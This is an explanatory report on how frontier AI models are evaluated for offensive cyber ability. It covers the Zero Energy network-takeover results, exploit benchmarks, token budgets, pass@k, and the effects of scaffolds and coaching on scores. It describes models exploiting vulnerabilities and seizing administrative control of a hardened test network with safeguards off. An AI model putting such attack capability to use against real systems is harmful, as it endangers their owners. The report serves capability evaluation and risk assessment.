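GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on complete attack scenarios and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. Scores on the short tasks improved much less because the older models already solved most of those tasks in two of the three areas. In the third, evasion (avoiding detection by security tools), GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.5. Evasion improved very little over three models, which an average of all three areas would hide.

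The two columns for GPT-5.6 Sol show that scores can change between reports even when the model's name doesn't. Its Atomic Challenges scores fell by four to six points, more than any difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in the first report. Its FrontierCyber success rate rose from 10% to 15%, but Irregular had changed the set of challenges. CyScenarioBench also went from 11 scenarios to 10. A comparison with the CyScenarioBench scores that Anthropic, Google and Meta have published would have to allow for such changes.

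FrontierCyber begins to fill the gap in tests of vulnerability discovery that Epoch AI pointed out in June. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a current mobile device. GPT-5.6 Sol had also found serious vulnerabilities, but GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe of them.

Success on FrontierCyber does not always require a model to discover a flaw itself. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol found a fix that the target's developers had added to their code 55 minutes before the test began. It had a working exploit within five hours of the fix being added, four days before the developers released the fix to users. This is a useful measure of how quickly a model can turn a new fix into an exploit, which is a different skill from finding an unknown flaw.

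Irregular also groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top group, "Elite". Since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult the challenges are for models. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

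OpenAI ran the public tests on GPT-6 Astra itself. It reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Only months earlier, the best model in CAISI's table had captured 57.2% of ExploitBench's flags. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

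One possible explanation for the drop from 100% to 39.0% is that the model learned about the older vulnerabilities during training, a risk that increased when Lee and Brumley published full transcripts of earlier attempts. The recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, or in some cases impossible. Either way, the original ExploitBench can no longer rank models at this level, and the newer scores can't either until someone tests other developers' models under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym is far above the 17% that Mythos Preview achieved in the original study, but OpenAI may have used a different budget and scaffold.

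### December 2026: Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest range it had built. Earlier ranges contained a planted route to the goal. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one has stronger security controls and no planted route, so the models had to find their own way in.

The range represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate sections, for corporate use, management, and research and development, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. The defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed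 or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that watches individual machines for signs of attack.

Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the network. AISI gave it the objective of gaining administrative control of the research section and no further guidance. A model passed if it recovered a secret belonging to that section's main administrator account.

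| Model | Complete takeovers | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

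Unlike the spring results on The Last Ones, these are decisive despite the small number of attempts. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts runs from 76% to 100%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its interval would run from 0% to 24%. Even if it had only two attempts and failed both, its upper limit would be 66%, still below GPT-6.2 Astra's lower limit of 76%. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors.

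Both Astra models succeeded every time, but they differed in speed and cost. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took a little over a third as long as the typical GPT-6 Astra run and cost about 40% as much. By success rate alone, the test was saturated for OpenAI's best models on its first use.

The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached "Critical", a capability threshold in the company's safety policy.

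Several conditions made the attack easier than AISI had intended, or easier than it would be against a well-defended company. The models' cyber safeguards were off. No security team or AI system responded to alerts, although automated endpoint protection was running. AISI had to switch off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

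AISI also found that a misconfigured router in the range let models reach protected internal services from outside without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, the models could skip the intended first stage of the attack. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the Astra models could move through a hardened network and take control of it than that they could break in from outside.

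These conditions matter less for the ranking of the three models, because all three faced the same range. The results might even understate what the Astra models can do, since AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could each improve performance.

The Astra models succeeded against a hardened network, while Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not defeat fully hardened targets. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two testers set different problems. Irregular's challenges involve real products with their own objectives and defences, whereas a network gives an attacker many systems whose weaknesses can be combined. A model could fail against the best-protected single product and still find a route through a network that follows many recommended practices.

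The technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it ranks only successive OpenAI models, it does not show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google. AISI expects to test other developers' models.

The older results are only weak evidence of how those models would do. Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 would probably have failed Zero Energy too. That is less certain for Mythos Preview. It roughly matched GPT-5.5 on puzzles but was better at developing exploits, and its newer version also did better on both of AISI's earlier ranges. Exploit development and the ranges test abilities closer to what Zero Energy requires.

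## How much does a score depend on the computing budget and the number of attempts?

A model's score can rise by half or more when testers let it use ten times as many tokens. It rises again if they count the best of several attempts instead of the average. Some models gain much more than others from these changes, which affects the gap between models and sometimes their ranking.

### Ten times the tokens

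AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and the industrial Cooling Tower range, with budgets from 10 million to 100 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 15.6 with 100 million, a gain of 59%. An attacker can get this gain by paying for a longer run, without any extra skill.

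Progress rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, the two averages give this approximate formula:

steps ≈ 9.8 + 5.8 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million)

Doubling the token budget adds about 1.7 steps, whether it goes from 10 to 20 million tokens or from 50 to 100 million, so each additional step takes more tokens than the last. If this rate held beyond the tested range, Opus 4.6 would need about 1.3 billion tokens to match Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps.

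Newer models also did better on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 eighteen months later. The best single run in the study completed 22 steps. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for that much progress and 14 hours for the whole range, though it later raised the 14 to 20. Models did much worse on Cooling Tower, where the most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

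AISI saw no plateau in this study, but a later analysis by its staff found that some models did level off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) defines a model as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, its score rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score, partly because a run that has completed the range has no more steps to gain. Each result on the range rests on only five attempts, so chance may have affected which models seemed to level off.

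Large budgets have only recently become so useful. Older models often lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so a longer run mostly added cost without improving results. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this began to change with models released in November 2025. AISI tested models with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular ran its own tests with up to 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method, which replaces the older part of a model's working record with a summary so that the record stays within the amount of text the model can take in at once. The larger budgets helped older models somewhat and newer models more. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens.

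### What a cap does to a ranking

If a model was still improving when it ran out of tokens, its score is only a lower bound on its capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore recommends reporting a curve that shows the score at every budget. Testers can draw this curve from a single set of long runs by recording how many tokens each success took. If a comparison gives scores at only one token cap, the gap between two models might be wider or narrower at a higher cap.

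A low token cap favours models that solve tasks with few tokens, and it cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so no model would have completed it under a cap of 10 million. AISI also estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

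A larger budget usually widens the gap between older and newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved capture-the-flag tasks with fewer output tokens. Their fitted trend implies that, for a task of average difficulty, the newest of the ten models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. Newer models were already ahead at low budgets, and their lead grew at higher ones because they gained more from each increase.

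The token budget can change the ranking of models with similar capability. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to about step 16. A test with a low enough token cap would have ranked GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 or just ahead of it.

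On AISI's shorter tasks, however, a much larger token budget did not change which models performed about equally well. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5. When AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks instead of 70, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This is good evidence that a low cap does not always distort a ranking, but the check is coarse because scores could move by several points without changing which models were the closest match. The matched models were also released only four or five months apart, so they probably benefited from extra tokens to a similar degree.

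Raising a limit helps only models that would otherwise reach it. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a test of finding and reproducing vulnerabilities in browsers' JavaScript engines, allows 90 minutes per task. Closed-weight models used all of that time on 23.3% of tasks, and open-weight models on only 4.6%. The open-weight models usually stopped before the limit, even though they solved fewer than 4% of the tasks. A longer limit alone would probably help them little, but a scaffold that made them continue might help.

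Testers can also mistake luck for the effect of a larger budget. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests whether models can find flaws in the rules that business software enforces, such as who may see which records. Its main test allowed 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The researchers then ran ten tasks with higher limits and recorded eight successes across three of them. Five of the eight finished within the original limits, so a second try under those limits might have produced them too. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $13.18 over 238 turns without proposing an answer.

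### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

A fair comparison gives each model the same budget, but testers have to decide which unit to measure it in. AISI uses tokens, which are easy to count and do not depend on prices or on how busy a developer's servers are. However, the amount of computing and text per token varies between models, because large models do more calculation per token than small ones and developers divide text into tokens differently.

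The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts depending on the model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1.19, Opus 4.6 would provide only about 1.4 million tokens.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared models at equal cost on 39 Cybench tasks. They gave each model three attempts per task and stopped any attempt that cost more than $2.10. They then rescored the same attempts, counting only successes that had cost $0.80 or less. Because both scores come from the same attempts, random variation between runs cannot explain the difference.

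| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Cost of all 117 attempts | Average tool uses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | $42 | 21 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | $49 | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | $95 | 24 |

(The last two figures for Opus 4.8 go with a slightly higher score, 76.2%.)

The models rank in the same order at both limits, but the gaps between them change. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 36 points at $0.80 and by 20 at $2.10. GPT-5.5 gained little from the larger budget because it had already solved nearly every task. Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points and might have gained more with a higher limit. At the prices used, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved about as many tasks with a $0.80 limit as Opus 4.8 did with a $2.10 limit.

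A limit of 50 tool uses would have lowered DeepSeek v4 Flash's score the most, even though its tool uses were cheap. Most models in the study had nearly all their successes within about 50 tool uses, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving more tasks after 800. It used its tools about six times as often as Opus 4.8.

Studies that use the same test also set different turn limits. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns per run on ExploitBench, while *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) allowed 2,000 and let runs continue after the model tried to stop. A higher score under the latter conditions would not show that its models were better than the ones Lee and Brumley tested.

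Giving each model the same amount of time suits questions about speed, such as whether an attacker could exploit a flaw before the system's owner installs the fix, but it penalizes models that run on slow servers. Comparing models at equal spending best reflects what an attacker with limited funds could achieve, though the ranking becomes outdated whenever a developer changes its prices.

Irregular proposes another measure, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In the Cybench comparison, this was about $0.39 for GPT-5.5, $0.48 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and $1.06 for Opus 4.8. In *SEC-bench Pro*, the open-weight models were the cheapest per task attempted but the most expensive per task solved, and one of them, GLM-5, cost more than $450 per success on V8. Across the whole test, Claude models running in Anthropic's Claude Code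 cost $71.58 per success, compared with $19.23 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex.

Cost per success also depends on the token cap. AISI and Irregular found that it is high at very low caps, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A tester who wants a realistic price should therefore calculate the cost per success at several caps and use the lowest figure.

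### One attempt or several

Running a model again is another way to spend more on a task. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. With *p* = 20%, pass@1 is 20%, pass@5 is 67% and pass@12 is 93%. The same model could appear weak or nearly perfect depending on which figure its tester published.

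In practice the rise is smaller, because a benchmark mixes tasks the model can do with tasks it can't. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others. Its average is still 20%, but its pass@5 is only 46%, and more attempts can never raise its score above 50%. Attempts at the same task are not independent when *p* is an average over many tasks, because a failed first attempt makes it more likely that the model cannot do the task, and so more likely that the next attempt will fail too. Faults in the test setup have the same effect if they spoil every attempt at a task.

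Published results show how large the difference can be between a model's average score and its pass@5, the share of tasks it solves at least once in five attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes both measures from AISI's tests on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) gives similar figures for a small model trained for security tasks and tested on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of student competition puzzles.

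| Model | Average success on one attempt | Attempts counted | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 5 | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 5 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| Cyber-Zero-14B | 7.7% | 2 | 14.8% | 9.6% |

GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 19 points on pass@5, more than its 14-point lead in average score. The formula predicts instead that the two models would be almost equal after five attempts.

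If AISI made its usual five attempts at each task, dividing the average by pass@5 gives a model's success rate on the tasks it solved at least once. This rate is about 74% for GPT-5.5 and 73% for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.5 led mainly because it could solve more tasks, and it was hardly more reliable on the tasks it could solve.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model AISI had tested on these tasks, but the second-highest average. AISI considered GPT-5.5's overall lead on the narrow tasks to be within the margin of error, so neither ranking is certain.

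### Published figures mix the conventions

Like AISI, Epoch AI uses the average success rate of single attempts for most tests in its index, but developers often count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Besides its pass@16 scores on cyber ranges, OpenAI has reported pass@12 on its capture-the-flag tasks, calculated from 16 attempts at each task. Epoch AI did, however, use a pass@8 figure for Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a test of attacks on 405 programs that handle money on the Ethereum blockchain.

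If a model solves a task once in 16 attempts, the task counts as 6% of a success in an average score and as a full success in pass@16. In pass@12 it normally counts as 75%, the chance that a random 12 of the 16 attempts include the successful one. Readers need the results for each task to convert one published score into another, because the formula for independent attempts overstates the gain from extra attempts.

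Counting several attempts also multiplies the budget. A pass@12 score with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt allows up to 120 million tokens per task, so it would be fairer to compare it with one attempt of that length. McFadyen and colleagues made this kind of comparison on five tests outside security. The most similar to hacking was TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks by typing commands. With 10 million tokens in total, models solved an average of 65.7% of its tasks in one long attempt and 72.0% in ten short ones, though Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the tokens, which suggests that they make better use of a long run. The researchers did not repeat this analysis on AISI's cyber tests, where attacks with many dependent steps might favour long attempts more.

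Whether pass@k or average success is more useful depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone working on a private copy of a program can keep trying until an exploit works, so pass@k is a reasonable guide. Against a live system, each failure may alert the defenders. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives this as one reason for using average success over three attempts on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. Its other reason is that a model that succeeds consistently is cheaper to use.

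Readers often cannot tell which conditions produced a score. McFadyen and colleagues checked about 60 publications that reported results on the tests in their study, most of them outside security. Of these publications, 69% did not state a token limit, 77% did not state a time limit and 56% did not state the number of attempts per task.

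## How much does a score depend on the tools and software around the model?

A model's score can double when testers move it to a different scaffold, the software that lets it act. Changes of this size can alter the ranking of models with similar ability, but so far they have not closed the largest gaps. On ExploitBench, a test of browser exploits, Mythos Preview led eight other models by a wide margin with and without coaching.

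Scaffolds can change a ranking if they raise some models' scores more than others, or if testers use different scaffolds for different models. A better scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the order and the gaps the same. Testing one model in several scaffolds can show how much the scaffold affects its score, but checking whether the order holds requires testing several models in several scaffolds.

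### Tools, prompts and tips

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models from 7 providers on all 200 puzzles of NYU CTF Bench. Its scaffold splits the work between a planner and an executor, which can be the same model or two different ones. The paper also reports a factorial experiment, which varies several features of the set-up in combination to separate their effects.

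Better tools raised scores. Models solved 9.5 percentage points more tasks on Kali Linux than on ordinary Ubuntu Linux, equivalent to 19 more tasks on a 200-task test. Kali is a version of Linux for security testing, and the system used came with more than 100 security tools installed.

When models already had the full set of tools, automatically written prompts and tips for each category of puzzle often lowered their scores. Using different models as planner and executor did not meaningfully help, and pairing a stronger model with a weaker one did worse than using one model for both roles.

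Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% of the tasks, the most of any model, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 52%. This seven-point gap is smaller than the effect of the tools. If one tester had run Opus 4.5 on Ubuntu and another had run Gemini 3 Pro on Kali, Gemini could easily have scored higher.

The gap is also uncertain. If each model had one attempt per task, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3 points in Gemini's favour to 17 in Claude's. Merves and colleagues also say that their scores partly reflect how well each model works with the scaffold's tools and with its own developer's interface.

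### One model in several scaffolds

Shi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds: Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, and OpenHands, which works with models from many developers. They used 615 tasks from CyberGym-E2E, which cover the process from finding a vulnerability to repairing it, and limited each attempt to $10 and 90 minutes. They also tested the larger Claude Opus 4.5, only in Claude Code, which provides a reference point for the size of the difference between scaffolds.

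| Model and scaffold | Triggered a fault | Completed the whole task | Repair only, with the fault already demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands | 9.3% | 5.4% | 68.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 18.1% | 10.6% | 77.4% |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 24.9% | 19.2% | 82.3% |

Using Claude Code nearly doubled Sonnet 4.5's successes on the whole task, from about 33 to 65, a difference too large to be luck. The score rose by 5.2 points, about 60% of the further gain from replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5.

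Part of the difference comes from the $10 spending limit on each attempt. OpenHands tended to load entire files into the model's context, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines, so attempts in OpenHands reached the limit sooner. A higher limit might narrow the gap between the scaffolds.

Shi and colleagues tested the other developers' models only in those developers' own tools. GPT-5.2-Codex, run in OpenAI's Codex, completed 20.7% of the tasks. Compared with that score, Sonnet 4.5 looks about half as capable in Claude Code and about a quarter as capable in OpenHands.

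*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) compares five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools, and they used the company's model alias2-mini throughout. They chose a model of middling ability because a leading one would solve the easier tasks in any scaffold, hiding the differences between scaffolds.

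The model solved 15 tasks each in Claude Code and Codex, 10 in each of two simpler scaffolds, and 7 in CAI (Cybersecurity AI), a scaffold that Alias Robotics staff helped to develop. The 95% interval for the difference between the best and worst scaffolds is about 2 to 46 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Only CAI stopped each attempt after $10 or 100 turns.

The model alias2-mini did better in Claude Code and Codex than in its own developer's scaffold, even though neither tool was built for it. A company's tool can therefore work well with another company's model. Although alias2-mini scored the same in both tools, its runs cost a total of $5,122 in Claude Code and $1,713 in Codex.

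### Nine models with and without coaching

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench includes a scaffold comparison. In the main version, every model runs in the same plain software, with the same instructions and six tools. The second version adds automatic reminders, for example to submit what the model has or to continue after stopping early. Lee and Brumley ran all nine models in both versions, and also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex.

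Each model attempted each of the 41 vulnerabilities three times in each version. Nine models in two versions, plus GPT-5.5 in Codex, make 19 combinations, for a total of 2,337 runs (19 × 41 × 3). The table shows the number of vulnerabilities on which a model reached each stage in at least one of its three runs.

| Model | Triggered the fault, plain | Triggered the fault, coached | Gained control inside V8, plain | Gained control inside V8, coached |
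|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 38 | 35 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 11 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 32 | 13 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 27 | 12 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from second to fifth in the ranking by control inside V8, and GPT-5.5 rose from third to second. Gemini led GPT-5.5 by three vulnerabilities without coaching but trailed it by 14 with coaching. Mythos Preview came first at every stage and was the only model to achieve arbitrary code execution in these two versions, on 18 vulnerabilities without coaching and 16 with it.

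Some of these changes are weak evidence of hacking ability. In the coached version, connection failures roughly tripled for Gemini and ended many runs early. It reached the faulty code on 29 vulnerabilities instead of 40, although almost every model manages that step. The small changes may be luck. On vulnerabilities where a model gained control inside V8 at all, it typically did so in about 60–80% of its runs, so repeating the three runs could easily change a total by one or two.

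GPT-5.5's rise from 13 to 22 is harder to dismiss because the model also did better in Codex, where it gained control on 20. Two quite different changes had a similar effect, so GPT-5.5 could probably do more than its score with the plain software suggested.

In Codex, GPT-5.5 also achieved code execution on one vulnerability, which no other publicly available model did in any version, but Mythos Preview achieved it on 18. Lee and Brumley did not run Mythos Preview in Claude Code, so their study does not show how the two models would compare if each used its developer's tool. In ExploitGym, which runs each model in its developer's tool, Mythos Preview's lead was smaller.

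Codex affected the cost of GPT-5.5's runs even more than their results, cutting the average from $51 per run in the plain software to $10. A comparison at equal spending would therefore favour GPT-5.5 much more if the tester used Codex.

In the coached runs, reminders to continue helped Kimi K2.6 somewhat, helped GLM 5.1 only in triggering a few more faults, and did not help MiniMax M2.7. Stopping early therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap between these three Chinese models and the leaders.

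### One agent or several

Some scaffolds run several copies of a model as a team. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared five ways of organising the work, with the same prompts, tools and limits for each. It used 20 small programs, of which ten were web services and ten were compiled programs, each with one planted vulnerability. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 each attempted every program under each arrangement, once with the source code and once without, for a total of 600 runs.

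A run counted as a success if the agents identified and demonstrated the vulnerability. The costs per run below are calculated from the published cost per success.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents work separately, and the best result counts | 64.2% | 9.2 cents |
| A planner's suggestion and one alternative go to separate branches | 51.7% | 8.0 cents |
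| One agent | 50.8% | 2.9 cents |
| Three agents vote on what to test | 45.8% | 9.7 cents |
| A central planner chooses one suspected flaw to test | 36.7% | 4.2 cents |

The best and worst arrangements are 27.5 points apart, while the models' averages differ by only 4.5 points: 52.0% for Kimi K2, 50.0% for GPT-5.2 and 47.5% for Opus 4.

Much of the winning arrangement's lead probably comes from extra attempts. It is essentially three single-agent runs with the best result kept, and it costs about three times as much as one run, even though every arrangement had the same limits. Extra spending did not help by itself, since the voting agents cost even more and did worse than a single agent. They tested at most two suspected flaws per run, while a single agent could work through a longer list.

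The advantage of three separate agents over one also depended on whether they could see the source code. It was 20.0 points without the code (95% interval 8.3 to 33.3) and 6.7 points with it, where the interval reached down to zero.

The test was poorly suited to separating the models. No run demonstrated the flaw in four of the 20 programs, and every run succeeded on two others, so those six programs could not show any difference. On the four unsolved programs, agents with the source code named the right kind of flaw in 49 of 60 runs, which suggests that the shared tools or the method of checking kept them from demonstrating it. The programs were also tiny, none longer than 44 lines. In ExploitBench, which used far harder targets and a wider range of models, the gap between the best model and the rest was much larger than the effect of the scaffold.

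### What has changed since 2024

The scaffold could have a large effect on older models' scores. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) tested 14 models on 15 original hacking tasks, using 80 configurations of models and set-ups and running each combination at least ten times. One experiment changed only the format in which a model had to write its commands. GPT-4o succeeded 24.7 percentage points more often with XML than with JSON, both common formats for text that programs need to read. The success rates of Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 72B varied much less between formats, and the researchers found no straightforward reason for the difference. Using JSON to test every model would therefore have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

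*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which early tests badly underestimated models. Meta reported success rates of 5% on one kind of memory error and 24% on a more advanced kind. Google's Project Zero team raised these to 100% and 76% by modifying the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of simple puzzles, researchers raised GPT-4o's score from about 40% to 92% in five weeks.

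Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, proposed crowdsourced elicitation as a remedy. The organiser offers prizes and lets outsiders compete to get the best performance from AI models, rather than relying on one team's idea of a good scaffold. They tried this at two capture-the-flag competitions in March 2025.

The first competition had 20 challenges. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of them, and the best ranked in the top 5% of about 400 registered teams. The team behind CAI had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, an individual competitor had spent 17, and Palisade used off-the-shelf Claude Code with instructions for puzzles. All three solved 19 challenges, so the test was too easy to show whether the extra work helped.

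The second competition was harder, with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 registered teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and Palisade's version of Claude Code solved 5. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. Its low score therefore reflected this gap in the scaffold more than the model's ability. However, these competitions were not controlled comparisons, because entrants could use different models.

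The results of crowdsourcing also depend on who takes part. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI, and none accepted, although the company behind CAI entered on its own initiative. A low score in an open competition could mean that the people with the best scaffolds did not enter.

Since then, general coding tools have caught up with specialised scaffolds. CAI was the best AI entrant at both competitions in 2025, but in the five-scaffold comparison of May 2026 it came last, behind Claude Code and Codex. Its lower limits may explain part of that result. *Cochise* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, describes a wider move from complex scaffolds to simple ones as models become more capable. If a model can plan a long attack by itself, software that plans for it adds little. Extra structure still seems to help smaller models in attacks across several machines.

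Better scaffolds can still reveal abilities that developers missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside testers have reportedly used scaffolding to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured.

Changes in scaffolds also make it harder to measure models' progress over time. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows success on the company's hard private tasks rising from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits the newer models and changed scaffolds it used over that period, along with better training data. Readers can't tell from the figures how much of the rise came from the models alone.

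### One scaffold for all, or the best for each?

Lee and Brumley argue for testing every model in the same plain software. They say that if the instructions, tools and limits are identical, differences in scores come from the models. If the software coached the models, a score meant to measure exploitation would also reflect how willing a model is to follow reminders. A single set of software is also less work to maintain and easier for others to reproduce.

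Running every model in the same software can still favour one family of models. GPT-5.5 gained control inside V8 on 13 vulnerabilities with the plain software and 20 with Codex. GPT-4o's results in 2024 depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of format. Many commercial tools also manage a model's growing record of its work, but the plain software did not. A model trained with that help may do worse without it.

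One argument for tailoring the scaffold to each model is that an attacker has no reason to use one that suits the model badly. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* argues that important decisions, such as whether to regulate a model, should be based only on the model's best-performing set-up. It counts a model as capable of a task if the model succeeds even once in any configuration, because a well-funded attacker could probably find a better configuration.

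When testers tailor the tools and software to a model, its score also reflects their effort. Reporting the best score from many configurations can inflate the result through luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt in all ten configurations, and testers make ten attempts with each. The highest of the ten scores will average about 74%, even though the configurations are equally good. Testers can avoid this inflation by choosing the best configuration on one set of attempts and reporting its score on another.

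Testing each model with its developer's own tool is a compromise. The developer has a strong reason to make the tool suit its models, so the score depends less on the tester, and many real users will work with the same product. But the score also reflects the developer's software engineering, and it can change when the developer updates the tool.

AISI has put concentrated effort into improving a scaffold, but when it compared open-weight and closed-weight models in 2026, it did no specific elicitation or optimisation for the open-weight ones. It acknowledges that its results therefore probably slightly underestimate those models' maximum capability, which would make them look a little further behind the closed models than they are. In the coached ExploitBench runs, the open-weight models GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 gained little, which is consistent with a small effect, but reminders are only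 one of many possible improvements.

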